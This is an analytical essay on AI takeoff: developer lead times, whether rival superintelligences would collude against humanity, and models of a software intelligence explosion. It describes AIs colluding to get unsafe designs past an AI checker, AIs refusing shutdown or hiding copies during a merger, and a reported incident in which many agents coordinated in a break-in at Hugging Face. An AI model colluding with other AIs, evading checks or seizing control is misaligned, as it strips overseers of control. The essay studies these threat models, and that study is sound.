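The lag is the only one of the three durations we can estimate from current data, and even this requires treating the gaps between today's AI models as a guide to the gaps between future AGIs. One public measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, summarises a model's ability in one score. GPT-4 stayed at the top for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes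 of leader since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

| Comparison | Gap | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Median time a model stays at the top of the index | About 7 weeks | Since February 2024 |
| Best open-weight models behind the best closed ones | 4 months on average, or 8 points | January to May 2026 |
| Chinese models behind American ones | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Since 2023 |

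Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four months behind the leading models, according to a figure Epoch AI published in May 2026. The gap can be longer on a single skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts them about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

The seven-week figure makes the leading companies look closer than they are, because a new top model can come from the same company as the old one. In Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI led from the release of GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 until June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 tied it. OpenAI replaced its own leading model three times in those six months, though in early February it was only 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic.

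Some changes of leader are too small to mean much. In June 2026 ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. Another version of the scores from Epoch AI has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, and each model's likely range is about 11 points wide.

Suppose the seven weeks and the seven months were lags between AGIs, and an attack still took 12 months and a defence 6. The leader would defeat a rival seven months behind, whose defence would be ready after 13 months, but not one seven weeks behind, whose defence would be ready after about 7.6 months. If all defences take equally long, whether the leader can win alone depends on its lead over the closest rival.

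*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Millidge, 2026) gives narrow gaps between competitors as one reason to expect several survivors. This reason holds only if attacks take longer to prepare than defences. If defences take longer, even a one-day lead is enough to win.

It is also unclear whether lags will shrink as AI research speeds up. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on a benchmark called WeirdML. Open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4. After OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, they took about four months to produce a similar kind of model, DeepSeek-R1, though R1 didn't fully catch up.

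Since then the lag seems to have stopped shrinking. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI put open-weight models three months behind, and the 2026 estimate is four. METR thinks Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in 2026 as a year earlier, so if lags shrank as research sped up, the open-weight lag should have fallen. This is weak evidence, because a one-month difference could be noise and Anthropic may have sped up more than other developers. But if lags stay the same while everything else gets faster, a single winner is more likely under the model.

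### What public releases hide

All these comparisons use publicly disclosed models, so they can understate a leader's lead. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025, a delay about as long as the average open-weight lag. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which it announced in May 2026 but hadn't released, has no score in Epoch AI's table. A company using AI to improve AI would have even more reason to keep its best system private.

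Public releases can overstate a company's lead. If one company releases a model in March and another spends until June testing an equally good one, an index based on release dates shows a three-month lead that doesn't exist. The company that seems to be ahead may be less cautious about releasing its models.

How far one model trails another also depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) measures how much earlier a closed model reached the same score on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. On that index GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model from June 2026, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, the closed model it matched. On Epoch AI's scores, the first American model to reach GLM-5.2's level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out about seven months earlier. Neither figure measures how long GLM-5.2's developers would need to catch the leader,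 Claude Fable 5, which was already nine points ahead on the Artificial Analysis index.

Followers can also stay close partly through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. A newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is about whether Chinese and open-weight developers can keep up with the leaders this way. Distillation works only while followers have access to the leaders' models. If companies stopped releasing their best systems during a takeoff, when lags matter most, followers could fall further behind.

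Secrecy would also make it harder for each project to know whether it was ahead, which in the model makes attacks less attractive. Governments might be less likely to go to war over a rival's progress if they couldn't see it, but a government that knew its rival was hiding something might assume the worst.

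## Would several superintelligences act as one power?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that rival AGIs could make a bargain and keep it. Yudkowsky expects that they would. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he thinks advanced AI would kill everyone, he writes that "any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent". If he is right, the number of systems that survive a takeoff matters much less to people, because all of them would act together against humanity.

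In one of Yudkowsky's examples, people ask one AI to design microscopic machines and another to check the design for dangers. Secretly, the designer wants to turn the universe into staples and the checker wants to turn it into paperclips. People hope the checker will expose a dangerous design, since it has no interest in staples. Yudkowsky thinks the designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets the design through. If the checker could verify this commitment, it would gain more by staying quiet. For readers who doubt that such commitments are possible, he offers a cruder version. The designer hides code in the design for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between the two AIs, and only the checker is clever enough to recognise it.

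He also imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He thinks the 20 would obviously cooperate with one another and leave people out, because their agreements would depend on reasoning about one another's code, which people can't do reliably.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know whether there will be several superintelligences, which they call a hard question in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. They write that one AI might dominate thanks to a breakthrough, or several might build a joint successor or fuse their minds to avoid losses from competing. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, a supplement about the AI in the book's takeover story, they say it doesn't really matter whether one AI or a collection carries out a plan against humanity.

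They use "a single AI" for any amount of machinery that doesn't seriously compete with itself. By that definition, AIs that cooperated closely enough would count as one AI, however many companies had built them. The disagreement is about how much competition would remain.

### Peace, exclusion and a shared goal

"Acting as one" can mean that the AIs avoid war with one another, that they leave people out of their agreements, or that they all come to pursue the same goal. Any of these could happen without the other two.

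| Case | Peace among the powerful? | Weaker side left out? | One shared goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AIs replace themselves with a joint successor | Yes | Yes, unless one of them cared about people | Yes |
| The three DAOs in Critch's flash economy | Yes, though each prepares for war | Yes | No |
| European empires in Africa, 1884 to 1914 | Mostly, until 1914 | Yes | No |
| AIs and people who trade under the same laws | Yes | No | No |

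The European empires divided most of Africa among themselves without inviting African rulers to the negotiations. They remained rivals, and in 1914 they went to war with one another. Neither their treaties nor their quarrels did much for the people they had colonised.

Whether the AIs exclude people matters most for human survival. People could lose everything to AIs that distrusted one another and had nothing in common except excluding them. Peace among the AIs matters too, because a war between superintelligences could kill everyone as a side effect. Whether the AIs share a goal makes little difference to people if none of the goals includes them. Yudkowsky's conclusion about the danger therefore requires less unity among the AIs than his phrase "a single agent" suggests.

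### Programs that read each other's code

Agreements between people often fail because nobody can be sure the others will keep them. Suppose two AIs agree to share a network of data centres. Each can keep the deal or try to seize the whole network. The table shows how good each outcome is for the two AIs, with the first AI's score first.

| | Second AI keeps the deal | Second AI cheats |
|---|---|---|
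| First AI keeps the deal | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First AI cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second AI keeps the deal, the first gets 5 by cheating and 3 by keeping it. If the second cheats, the first gets 1 by cheating and 0 by keeping it. Cheating is better either way, and the second AI can reason the same way. So both cheat and get 1, although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

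In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which each player submits a computer program that chooses for it after reading the other player's program. One such program keeps the deal if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise cheats. If both players submit it, both get 3. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program cheats and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so this pair of programs is an equilibrium.

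The arrangement is fragile, because two programs that do exactly the same thing will cheat each other if their code differs by even one space. In 2014 six researchers, including both Yudkowsky and Christiano, described a more flexible program that keeps the deal only if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will keep it too.

Two such programs will both keep the deal rather than wait for each other forever, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Suppose a system of logic can prove that if a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. Löb showed that the system can then prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs keep the deal". If it had a proof, each program would find that proof and keep the deal, which would make the statement true. Anyone who can read the two programs can prove this. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has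 a proof, so both programs find it and keep the deal. The programs don't have to be identical. Critch later showed that the method can also work when each program can look only for proofs up to a certain length, as any real computer must.

These results show that selfish players who meet only once can cooperate. But the results depend on several assumptions that might not hold for rival superintelligences.

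| Assumption | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| Each AI reads the program that the other will really run | An AI could show a harmless program and run a different one |
| The program doesn't change after the inspection | The AI or its developers could retrain it |
| The reader can prove what the program will do | A modern AI consists of billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows how to prove much about its behaviour |
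| Both players choose a program of this kind | Two programs that always cheat are an equilibrium too |
| There is one obvious deal to make | Real deals can divide the gains in many ways |
| Nobody stops the inspection | Companies and armies keep their models secret from rivals |

The last problem might be the hardest to solve during a takeoff. A company can examine its own AI with every tool it has, but a competitor's AI can't examine it that way. One participant in these debates therefore thought that AIs with different owners would have more trouble agreeing with one another than their owners would have controlling them. This argument holds only if the owners can understand what they examine.

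Inspection doesn't have to be perfect, however. Suppose an AI secretly plans to cheat, and its partner keeps the deal unless it detects the plan. If the partner detects it, both cheat and get 1; otherwise the cheater gets 5. With a detection rate of 60%, cheating brings an average of 2.6, which is worse than the 3 from honesty. Any rate above 50% makes honesty the better choice. But the required rate rises with the gain from cheating. If successful cheating were worth 101, perhaps because it gave the cheater control of the world, the partner would have to detect more than 98% of attempts. Deals over a few data centres might therefore hold even though deals that leave one side open to a decisive strike do not.

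### Cooperating by prediction

Yudkowsky thinks the AIs could cooperate without seeing one another's code. Each could imagine a range of minds that the others might have, estimate how likely those minds are to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate is high enough. This relies on logical decision theory, a family of ideas according to which an agent should choose as if it were also deciding for everyone who reasons the same way.

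In the data-centre example, suppose an AI thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival will make the same choice. If it keeps the deal, it expects 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. If it cheats, it expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. Keeping the deal is better whenever the chance of a match is above five in seven, or about 71%.

Many decision theorists reject this reasoning, arguing that the first AI's choice doesn't change its rival's, so cheating still gains one or two points whatever the rival does. The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about whether the match between the AIs' choices gives either one a reason to cooperate. Yudkowsky's claim about prediction therefore depends partly on which decision theory superintelligences would use, which nobody can test yet.

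Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argues that superintelligences would converge on similar reasoning. There are many ways to reason badly, but there is usually a best thing to do for a given goal and situation, and better reasoners will agree more often about what it is. He compares superintelligences to two criminals who know each other well and have agreed to pretend they spent an evening in a café. If the police question them separately, each can guess what food the other will claim to have eaten. A third criminal who hardly knows them will get the details wrong. In his comparison, people are like the third criminal and are left out because they can't predict the others, even if nobody wishes them harm.

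Good reasoners would probably agree about physics and about one another's abilities. That agreement might not settle how to divide the universe, because each would prefer a different division.

### Merging goals

AIs might avoid the problem of trust by merging into one AI. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares them to two companies that want to cooperate. If the companies trade, they have to haggle, enforce contracts and miss some opportunities, because neither knows everything the other knows. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on another, because a large company's managers don't always serve its owners.

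Two AIs could avoid this last problem by building a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then giving it everything they own. They would have to check the new AI only once, while building it. Dai thinks this is much easier than working out what code an existing AI is actually running. He concludes that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one, which would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The treaty AI in *AI 2027* is a fictional example of such a successor.

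In a later online discussion, a participant described how the handover might go. The two AIs agree on a design and build it somewhere that both can watch. They transfer their resources to it a little at a time and then shut down. Either AI could still cheat by refusing to shut down or hiding a copy of itself, but a gradual handover limits how much it could gain by cheating at each stage.

Dai also considers minds that can't merge but can rewrite their own goals. A group of them could all adopt the same combined goal, and a trusted outsider could check that they had. He notes that groups might stop combining once only two were left, because there would be no outsider to check their agreement. So even if his argument is right, some kinds of AI might end up as two powers instead of one.

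The AIs could also struggle to agree on the weights. Suppose staples and paperclips take the same amount of steel to make, and the joint successor gives paperclips a weight of 51% and staples 49%. It would make only paperclips, because each gram of steel adds slightly more to its score that way. An AI that wanted staples would insist on a fixed share of the steel or a coin toss instead. AIs could compromise more easily if their goals had diminishing returns, so that the millionth staple mattered less than the first.

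Inspection and merging help AIs enforce a deal, but they don't determine which deal to make. Each side will want the larger share, and either might threaten to wreck the resources unless it gets it. People have no agreed way to tell a hard bargain from extortion, and it isn't obvious that more intelligent AIs would find one.

AIs with different goals would have a reason to avoid war, because it would destroy things that both sides could use. Suppose a war between two equally strong AIs would destroy 20% of everything. Each would have an even chance of winning the remaining 80%, worth 40% on average, so both would prefer to split everything in half. This is a reason to doubt the view, held by some writers, that AIs with different goals would be mortal enemies because the universe can't be all paperclips and all pencils.

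That agreement would be safe only while the two stayed about equally strong. If one of them later had a 90% chance of winning, a war would bring it 72% on average, so it would gain by breaking the agreement unless a merger had made that impossible. Millidge thinks competing and cooperating AIs could still reach a fairly stable balance that lasted well into a period of explosive progress. If he is right, the AIs could be at peace without sharing a goal. But even a temporary alliance could last long enough for them to take control from people.

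### Bargaining without people

Ruthenis thinks the arguments about code and decision theory are plausible but unnecessary. He says powerful groups that hate each other already combine against weaker ones, as rival colonial powers did. He attributes this to how easily the powerful groups communicate with one another. They negotiate often and understand one another quickly, so each deal protects their interests better than those of people who seldom take part.

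He imagines a member of a pre-industrial tribe who tries to play two industrial nations off against each other. The nations are old enemies, and the tribe can lead one of them to valuable resources. The tribesman makes a sensible offer to one side and leaks a few secrets to the other. But the two nations meet many times before his next meeting, and both soon realise what he is doing. The side that was losing makes the other a better offer than he ever could, and they share the territory and leave the tribe out.

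Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with animals. A farmer who takes eggs from a hen doesn't lose his neighbours' trust, because nobody regards it as theft. Likewise, one AI could take people's property without making other AIs expect it to steal from them. They also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. Nobody could say exactly how the human residents would get round these laws, but the mice would soon have little real power.

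Hanson is more hopeful. He compares the future to a country where people might retire. They would no longer have useful skills to sell, but they could live comfortably if the robots kept peace among themselves with the same law they used with people. Dai replies in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs which had merged their goals would need no laws among themselves, so people couldn't rely on those laws for protection. He also warns that an AI people can shut down or alter would be a poor partner for one they can't, so competition would favour AIs that are free to join such mergers.

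*AI Rights for Human Safety* proposes giving AIs the legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue, as companies already can. People and AIs could then make many small trades over a long time, and both would lose more from a war than they could win by it. This would make peace more likely, as trade does between countries. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that people will soon have nothing a superintelligence wants to buy. Another problem is that an AI that accepts a fair deal while it is weak may have no reason to keep it after a year of rapid improvement.

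Whether AIs would leave people out of a deal should depend on how much power people still have. Suppose two AIs and humanity are dividing something worth 100, and any two of them can overpower the third. If the AIs agree to take 50 each, people can offer one of them 60 and keep 40. The other AI can then offer that AI 70, and so on, so no deal is secure. Humanity is as likely a partner here as either AI. If an AI cared somewhat about people, it might prefer them as allies, as democracies often prefer one another.

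If the two AIs can win without people, neither gains anything by including them. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the AIs have reached this point. Before then, people would have to make an offer an AI could believe and know whether to believe its answer. Ruthenis's tribesman failed even though he had something valuable to offer.

### Drexler's and Barnett's objections

In an online exchange with Yudkowsky in the early 2020s, Drexler objected that this argument had led researchers to dismiss many promising uses of AI for fear of collusion. He thought a claim with such large consequences needed something like a proof, and that talk about generic "smart entities" didn't provide it.

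Yudkowsky answered that there would be no proof that superintelligences would always cooperate, because among all possible minds, some set of 20 would surely betray one another. He was asking about the superintelligences that people could realistically produce with current training methods. If 20 entities much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, he thought it was arrogant to expect that people could prevent it. He expected them to cooperate even if their goals differed, provided that the goals weren't exact opposites.

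Drexler replied that very capable systems need not have open-ended goals, and that without such goals they would have little to gain from a secret alliance. He pointed out that developers train language models to predict text, which gives them no direct reason to seek power, even though they can play characters who seek it. In his view, collusion requires that the systems have goals beyond their tasks, that they recognise one another as possible partners, and that each expects enough of the others to join in, so preventing any one of these would be enough to prevent collusion.

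The number of systems can also matter. Suppose 20 AIs have a secret plan that fails if any of them reveals it, and each has an independent 95% chance of staying quiet. The chance that all of them stay quiet is about 36%. If each had a 99% chance, it would be about 82%. Yudkowsky would say the chances aren't independent, because AIs that reason alike will all stay quiet or all talk. If so, adding more AIs gives little protection unless they differ from one another, and developers might not be able to produce those differences if they all use similar data and methods.

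Yudkowsky accepted that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but asked how people would use them to stop someone else's stronger AI from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered, as he does about any dangerous agent, that people could first use systems with limited tasks to build defences. They disagree here mostly about time, because Drexler's plan requires building things in the physical world and a fast takeoff might not leave long enough to do that.

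Matthew Barnett agrees that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than people do, but he argues that this ability will probably grow gradually and to different degrees in different systems. People would therefore see power becoming concentrated in AI agents little by little, notice the harms before they became extreme, and have a chance to pull back. He expects humans to hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better than they are at coordinating, so humans would never face a flawless alliance of AIs while still in charge. He also thinks that even powerful agents usually lose less through laws and compromise than through war, and that a group that coordinates unusually well wouldn't necessarily bring down the legal system.

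A gradual increase in AIs' ability to coordinate can still end with AIs that act as one, and Barnett doesn't deny this. He claims that people would have warnings on the way, but an alliance that depended on secrecy would give fewer signs as its members became more skilled. His reasoning is more convincing for the early stages, when AIs would make clumsy attempts to cooperate that people could catch. It also works best with a slow takeoff. If AI went from modestly to vastly better than people at coordinating within a few weeks, people would have little time to react even if every step were visible.

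Another reason his argument offers limited comfort is that AIs would already be in control by the time they could combine perfectly. People would then depend on the laws and habits that developed before the handover. Dai thinks the AIs would drop these once they no longer needed them, while Barnett thinks they would usually find them worth keeping.

Yudkowsky's argument is less relevant to the production web, gradual disempowerment and part two of *What failure looks like*, because none of them requires the AIs to make a pact. Someone who rejects everything Yudkowsky says about deals between superintelligences could still expect people to lose control in one of these ways.

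### What language models do with one another

In 2025 Akata, Schulz and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* how language models behaved in two-player games lasting ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 looked after its own interests well but didn't forgive. If its opponent cheated once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It did worse in a game where the players do best by taking turns, because it kept choosing the option it preferred. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

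Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and a set of simple programmed strategies. Strategies that scored well made up a larger share of the players in the next phase. The researchers also varied the chance that a match would end after each round. When this chance is 75%, players rarely have time to punish a cheat. With the scores in the table above, cheating a partner that never forgives would earn about 5.3 points on average, against 4 for cooperating throughout. Google's Gemini mostly cheated under these conditions, while OpenAI's model kept cooperating and lost share to players that took advantage of it. Anthropic's Claude was the most willing to resume cooperation after a betrayal.

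These models are much weaker than those of late 2026 and far from superintelligent. They could not read one another's code, and they had no goals of their own that depended on the result. Still, the experiments suggest that general ability doesn't automatically bring skill at cooperation, since GPT-4 could explain the logic of taking turns better than most people but failed to take turns. They also show that models from different developers can behave differently in the same game, which fits Barnett's expectation that some AIs will coordinate better than others.

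METR's investigation found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. This is striking evidence that AI agents can organise themselves without instructions to do so, but weaker evidence that rival AIs would cooperate. The agents came from one developer and had similar training, and a way into the system would help many of them at once. An agent can also predict a near-copy of itself much more easily than an AI from another developer. Even among these agents, one noted in its reasoning that helping another would not benefit its own task, and justified the help by the chance that the group would find a route it could use too. This looks more like doing a favour in the hope of a return than acting as part of a single mind.

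A closer test of Yudkowsky's claim would use AIs from different developers, give them conflicting goals, and let them gain by cheating one another as well as by cheating people. If they still made deals that left people out, and did so more often as the models improved, that would support his argument in a way the July episode can't. If the models also got better at cheating one another, people might have more to fear from a war between AIs than from an alliance.

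## How much thinking pays: the assumption both camps share

Yudkowsky is the best-known representative of people who expect one AI to pull far ahead, and Christiano of those who expect many to rise together. They agree on much about how much extra intelligence achieves. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that an AI that improved its own thinking could start a rapid chain of further improvements. In his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano called an intelligence explosion very likely. He objected to many of the claims and assumptions in Yudkowsky's paper, but wrote, "I don't disagree with the central thesis or with most of the arguments." They disagree about what the world will look like when the explosion starts, particularly whether slightly weaker AI will already have transformed it.

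"Returns to intelligence" is a common name for what more or better thinking achieves. The term covers four different questions, and the table gives a case of high returns and a case of low returns for each.

| Question | Thinking pays well | Thinking pays badly |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI research speed itself up? | A better AI finds the next improvement sooner | Each improvement uses up easy ideas, so the next takes longer |
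| How far above human ability is there room to go? | Chess, where programs are far better than any person | Noughts and crosses, which a child can play perfectly |
| How much power over the world does better thinking buy? | Breaking an enemy's codes in a war | Studying last week's lottery numbers |
| Does one large mind beat many smaller ones? | Working out a long proof | Searching a forest for a lost child |

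A field can have plenty of room above human skill even if that skill doesn't help build better AI or bring power elsewhere. Chess programs became far better than the best human players, but skill at chess doesn't help a program write a better chess program, and it brings no power outside the game.

### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

Yudkowsky is mainly interested in returns on cognitive reinvestment, his term for how much an AI gains by using its improved thinking to improve itself again. He describes what might happen if the returns were low, middling or high.

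If the returns to more thinking were low, an AI's self-improvement would fizzle out. On many computing problems, ten times as much work brings only one more step of progress. An AI that put in 1,000 units of work would gain three steps. If each step added one unit to its capacity for work, it would then have 1,003 units, and the extra three would bring almost no further progress.

If the returns on thinking were moderate, economic growth would rise smoothly as machines did a larger share of the world's thinking, and no single AI would contribute more than a tiny part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.

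If more thinking brought large gains in capability, the first AI to keep improving would rewrite its own software and rent or steal more computers. It would become vastly more capable before anyone could build a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky expects high returns, partly because of human evolution. As far as he can tell from fossils and tools, evolution didn't need ten times as long for each further improvement in our ancestors' brains. Evolution works blindly, and people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their own brains or speed up their neurons, so he expects a mind that could do this to improve faster and faster. He admits that the comparison is very simplified. Natural selection probably favored better brains more and more strongly over that period, which could have hidden that each improvement was getting harder.

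His comparison of self-improving AI to a nuclear pile also shows that the strength of a feedback loop doesn't fix its speed. In Enrico Fermi's pile in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because it depended on the roughly 0.6% of neutrons that came out late. If the prompt neutrons, which come out almost immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, software changes are like the prompt neutrons, and new chip factories or laboratory equipment are like the late ones. A loop that depended on factories could therefore grow without limit and still give people years to react.

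### The condition for an explosion

A simple model shows when the software part of the loop speeds up. Let S be the level of AI software and R the total amount of research anyone has done on it so far, and suppose that

S = Rʳ

The exponent r, the software feedback strength, is the number of times software doubles when total research doubles once. If r is 2, doubling the research doubles the software twice, which makes it four times as good.

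To reach level S, total research has to reach S^(1/r). Each doubling of software therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it. When people do the research, that is all there is to it. But if AI does the research, software that is twice as good also gets through the work twice as fast. The time each doubling takes, compared with the previous one, is therefore

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

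In the table, the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.71 times | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4, 1 | About 11 months |
| 1 | The same | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 20 months |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 124 months |

When r is 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that an endless series of doublings would finish in under 14 months. Nothing can double forever, so the process must eventually reach a limit. When r is 0.5, the loop gradually weakens.

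A loop that slows down can still cause a fast takeoff if it starts fast enough. If r is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a week, the first four doublings take 1, 2, 4 and 8 weeks, and software becomes 16 times as good in under four months. So r determines whether progress speeds up, but how much changes in the first year also depends on how fast progress is at the start.

### What experiments do to the loop

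AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a quick takeoff may leave no time to build much more of it. Davidson and Houlden include this limit in their model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025). They imagine an AI company that can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total.

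On the middle estimates, progress would become only about 15 times as fast. In these estimates, thinking accounts for half of progress and experiments for the other half, so researchers who think 30 times as fast would speed it up by the square root of 30, or about 5.5 times. Having 30 times as many researchers would speed it up by a further 2.8 times or so, which is less because some of them would duplicate one another's work.

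Scarce experiments also reduce r. In the model, r is proportional to the share of progress that comes from thinking. With a share of 50%, the middle estimate of r is 1.2. If experiments didn't matter at all, r would be 2.4, and progress would speed up sharply. If the share were 40%, r would be 0.96, and progress would slow down. So a fairly small disagreement about how much AI research depends on experiments can determine whether someone expects the loop to accelerate.

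The model also assumes that clever researchers can always partly make up for missing computers, for example by running smaller tests. That may stop being true. If 1,000 researchers share 100 test runs a day, better thinking will help them choose better runs. Once they are choosing as well as anyone could, another 1,000 researchers would add nothing, and the number of chips would limit progress. Davidson and Houlden say this assumption is important. Someone who rejects it could accept all their other numbers and still expect a much smaller explosion.

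### How much room lies above human ability

Yudkowsky thinks people are far from the best possible thinkers. They play chess with visual systems that evolved to spot tigers, and most of them can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. By 2013, a chess program doing 2.8 billion operations per second could play far better than Garry Kasparov, a former world champion. By a crude estimate, a human brain does about 10¹⁶ operations per second, several million times as many.

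Chess may exaggerate the gap between people and machines, since humans didn't evolve to play it. The gap is probably smaller for skills that helped our ancestors survive, such as seeing, walking and judging other people's intentions. Research draws on both kinds of skill, so we can't infer from chess alone how much better than people a machine could be at research.

Davidson and Houlden estimate the room for improvement by comparing how much computation humans and AI need to learn. A human brain does about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years. They suppose that the first AI able to automate AI research will need 10²⁸ to train, or 10,000 times as many, and they allow for anything from 100 to a million times. Learning as efficiently as humans do would therefore give large gains.

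They think a machine could also learn much more efficiently than a person. People take in little data for the size of their brains, spend most of their time on things unrelated to their work, and can't copy what a colleague knows. Better data and learning methods might improve efficiency another 10,000-fold to 10-billion-fold. In total, they estimate that software could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before reaching its limits.

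They say this is their least certain estimate. In the historical record they use, training efficiency never improved much more than 100-fold, which happened over three years for a model called GPT-2. Even a million-fold gain would be far beyond that.

### What the estimates add up to

Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's study of image-recognition software, in which the software's efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. They then make five adjustments to estimate r for a software explosion.

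| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image-recognition software | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers improve AI after training too, for example by fine-tuning it | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't exploit ever larger sets of chips | 1.7 |
| Easy ideas will be scarcer by about 2030 | 1.2 |

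The estimate rises to 4 before ending close to where it started. Each adjustment is a judgement. Accepting only the upward ones would give 4, and accepting only the downward ones would give about 0.4. Davidson and Houlden use nearly the same range, 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 58% chance that r is above 1.

The estimate of r also depends on how researchers measure progress. Epoch AI found that image-recognition efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, using a different method, found that it doubled every 16. If the slower figure is right, the starting value of r falls from 1.4 to about 0.8, and progress would slow unless something else raised r.

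Davidson and Houlden base their estimate of the speed of progress at the start partly on interviews with five AI researchers. The researchers estimated that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster if AI automated the research, with an average of about 5. When they estimated the gains from each source separately, the average was 14. Davidson and Houlden settle on 8 times faster for software progress, which is lower than most of the estimates they list.

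They ran their model many times, varying these quantities, and compared progress from software alone with recent progress from software and chips together.

| Amount of progress | Chance that it happens within one year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

They recommend rounding these to 60%, 40%, 20% and 10% because the inputs are so uncertain. Three years is about the time between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. Repeating that progress within one year would be dramatic, especially if it began from AI that could already do its developers' jobs, but it would still be much slower than the takeoff lasting hours or days that some versions of the fast view describe.

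With the middle value of every estimate in their formula, nearly all of the speed comes from the jump at the start, when AI takes over the research, and very little comes from AI improving AI faster and faster. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year, compared with four times a year recently. Those 26 doublings amount to a little over three years of overall progress. The pace peaks after about three months, at only about 16% above its starting speed, and by the end of the year each doubling takes about three times as long as the first one did.

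The way automation arrives therefore matters a lot. A company that automated its research in a week would see a sudden gain, while one that took five years would see the same gain arrive gradually. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of the model with gradual automation and reached much the same conclusion about how fast progress would become. So the model is as consistent with the visible build-up Christiano expects as it is with a surprise.

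The model leaves out factors that could make its forecast too slow or too fast. It assumes that the number of chips stops growing, which is probably too cautious. It also assumes that nobody pauses to check the AI's work or deal with legal risks, although by 2026 human code review was already delaying work at Anthropic. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of an explosion faster than the central forecast behind *AI 2027* at about 20%, while Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement.

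A newer paper by nine economists tries to settle what would count as evidence. In a METR (2026) post about the paper, two of them explain that people use "recursive self-improvement" in very different senses, which has caused a lot of confusion. One of the paper's terms is "self-sustaining acceleration", which Envisioning's *Self-sustaining acceleration* defines as AI progress that maintains or increases its own pace purely because AI output goes back into making more AI.

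By this standard, faster progress at an AI company isn't enough. Anthropic's index showed AI leading 26% of the company's research in August 2026, but a company that was also buying chips and hiring people would speed up anyway. A better test would hold computing power and staff steady for several months to see whether progress continued at the same pace. Companies in a race have little reason to do this on purpose, although a chip shortage might force them to.

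### From better thinking to power

An AI could improve very quickly and still have trouble changing the world. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a self-improving AI learns to predict the shapes of proteins. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours. It uses the proteins to build molecular machines, which then build faster computers.

Part of this scenario has already happened. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. It was a specialised program, and no molecular factories followed. This shows that AI could reach one of the scenario's main milestones without giving anyone much power. It doesn't refute the scenario, because designing a working machine out of proteins is much harder than predicting their shapes.

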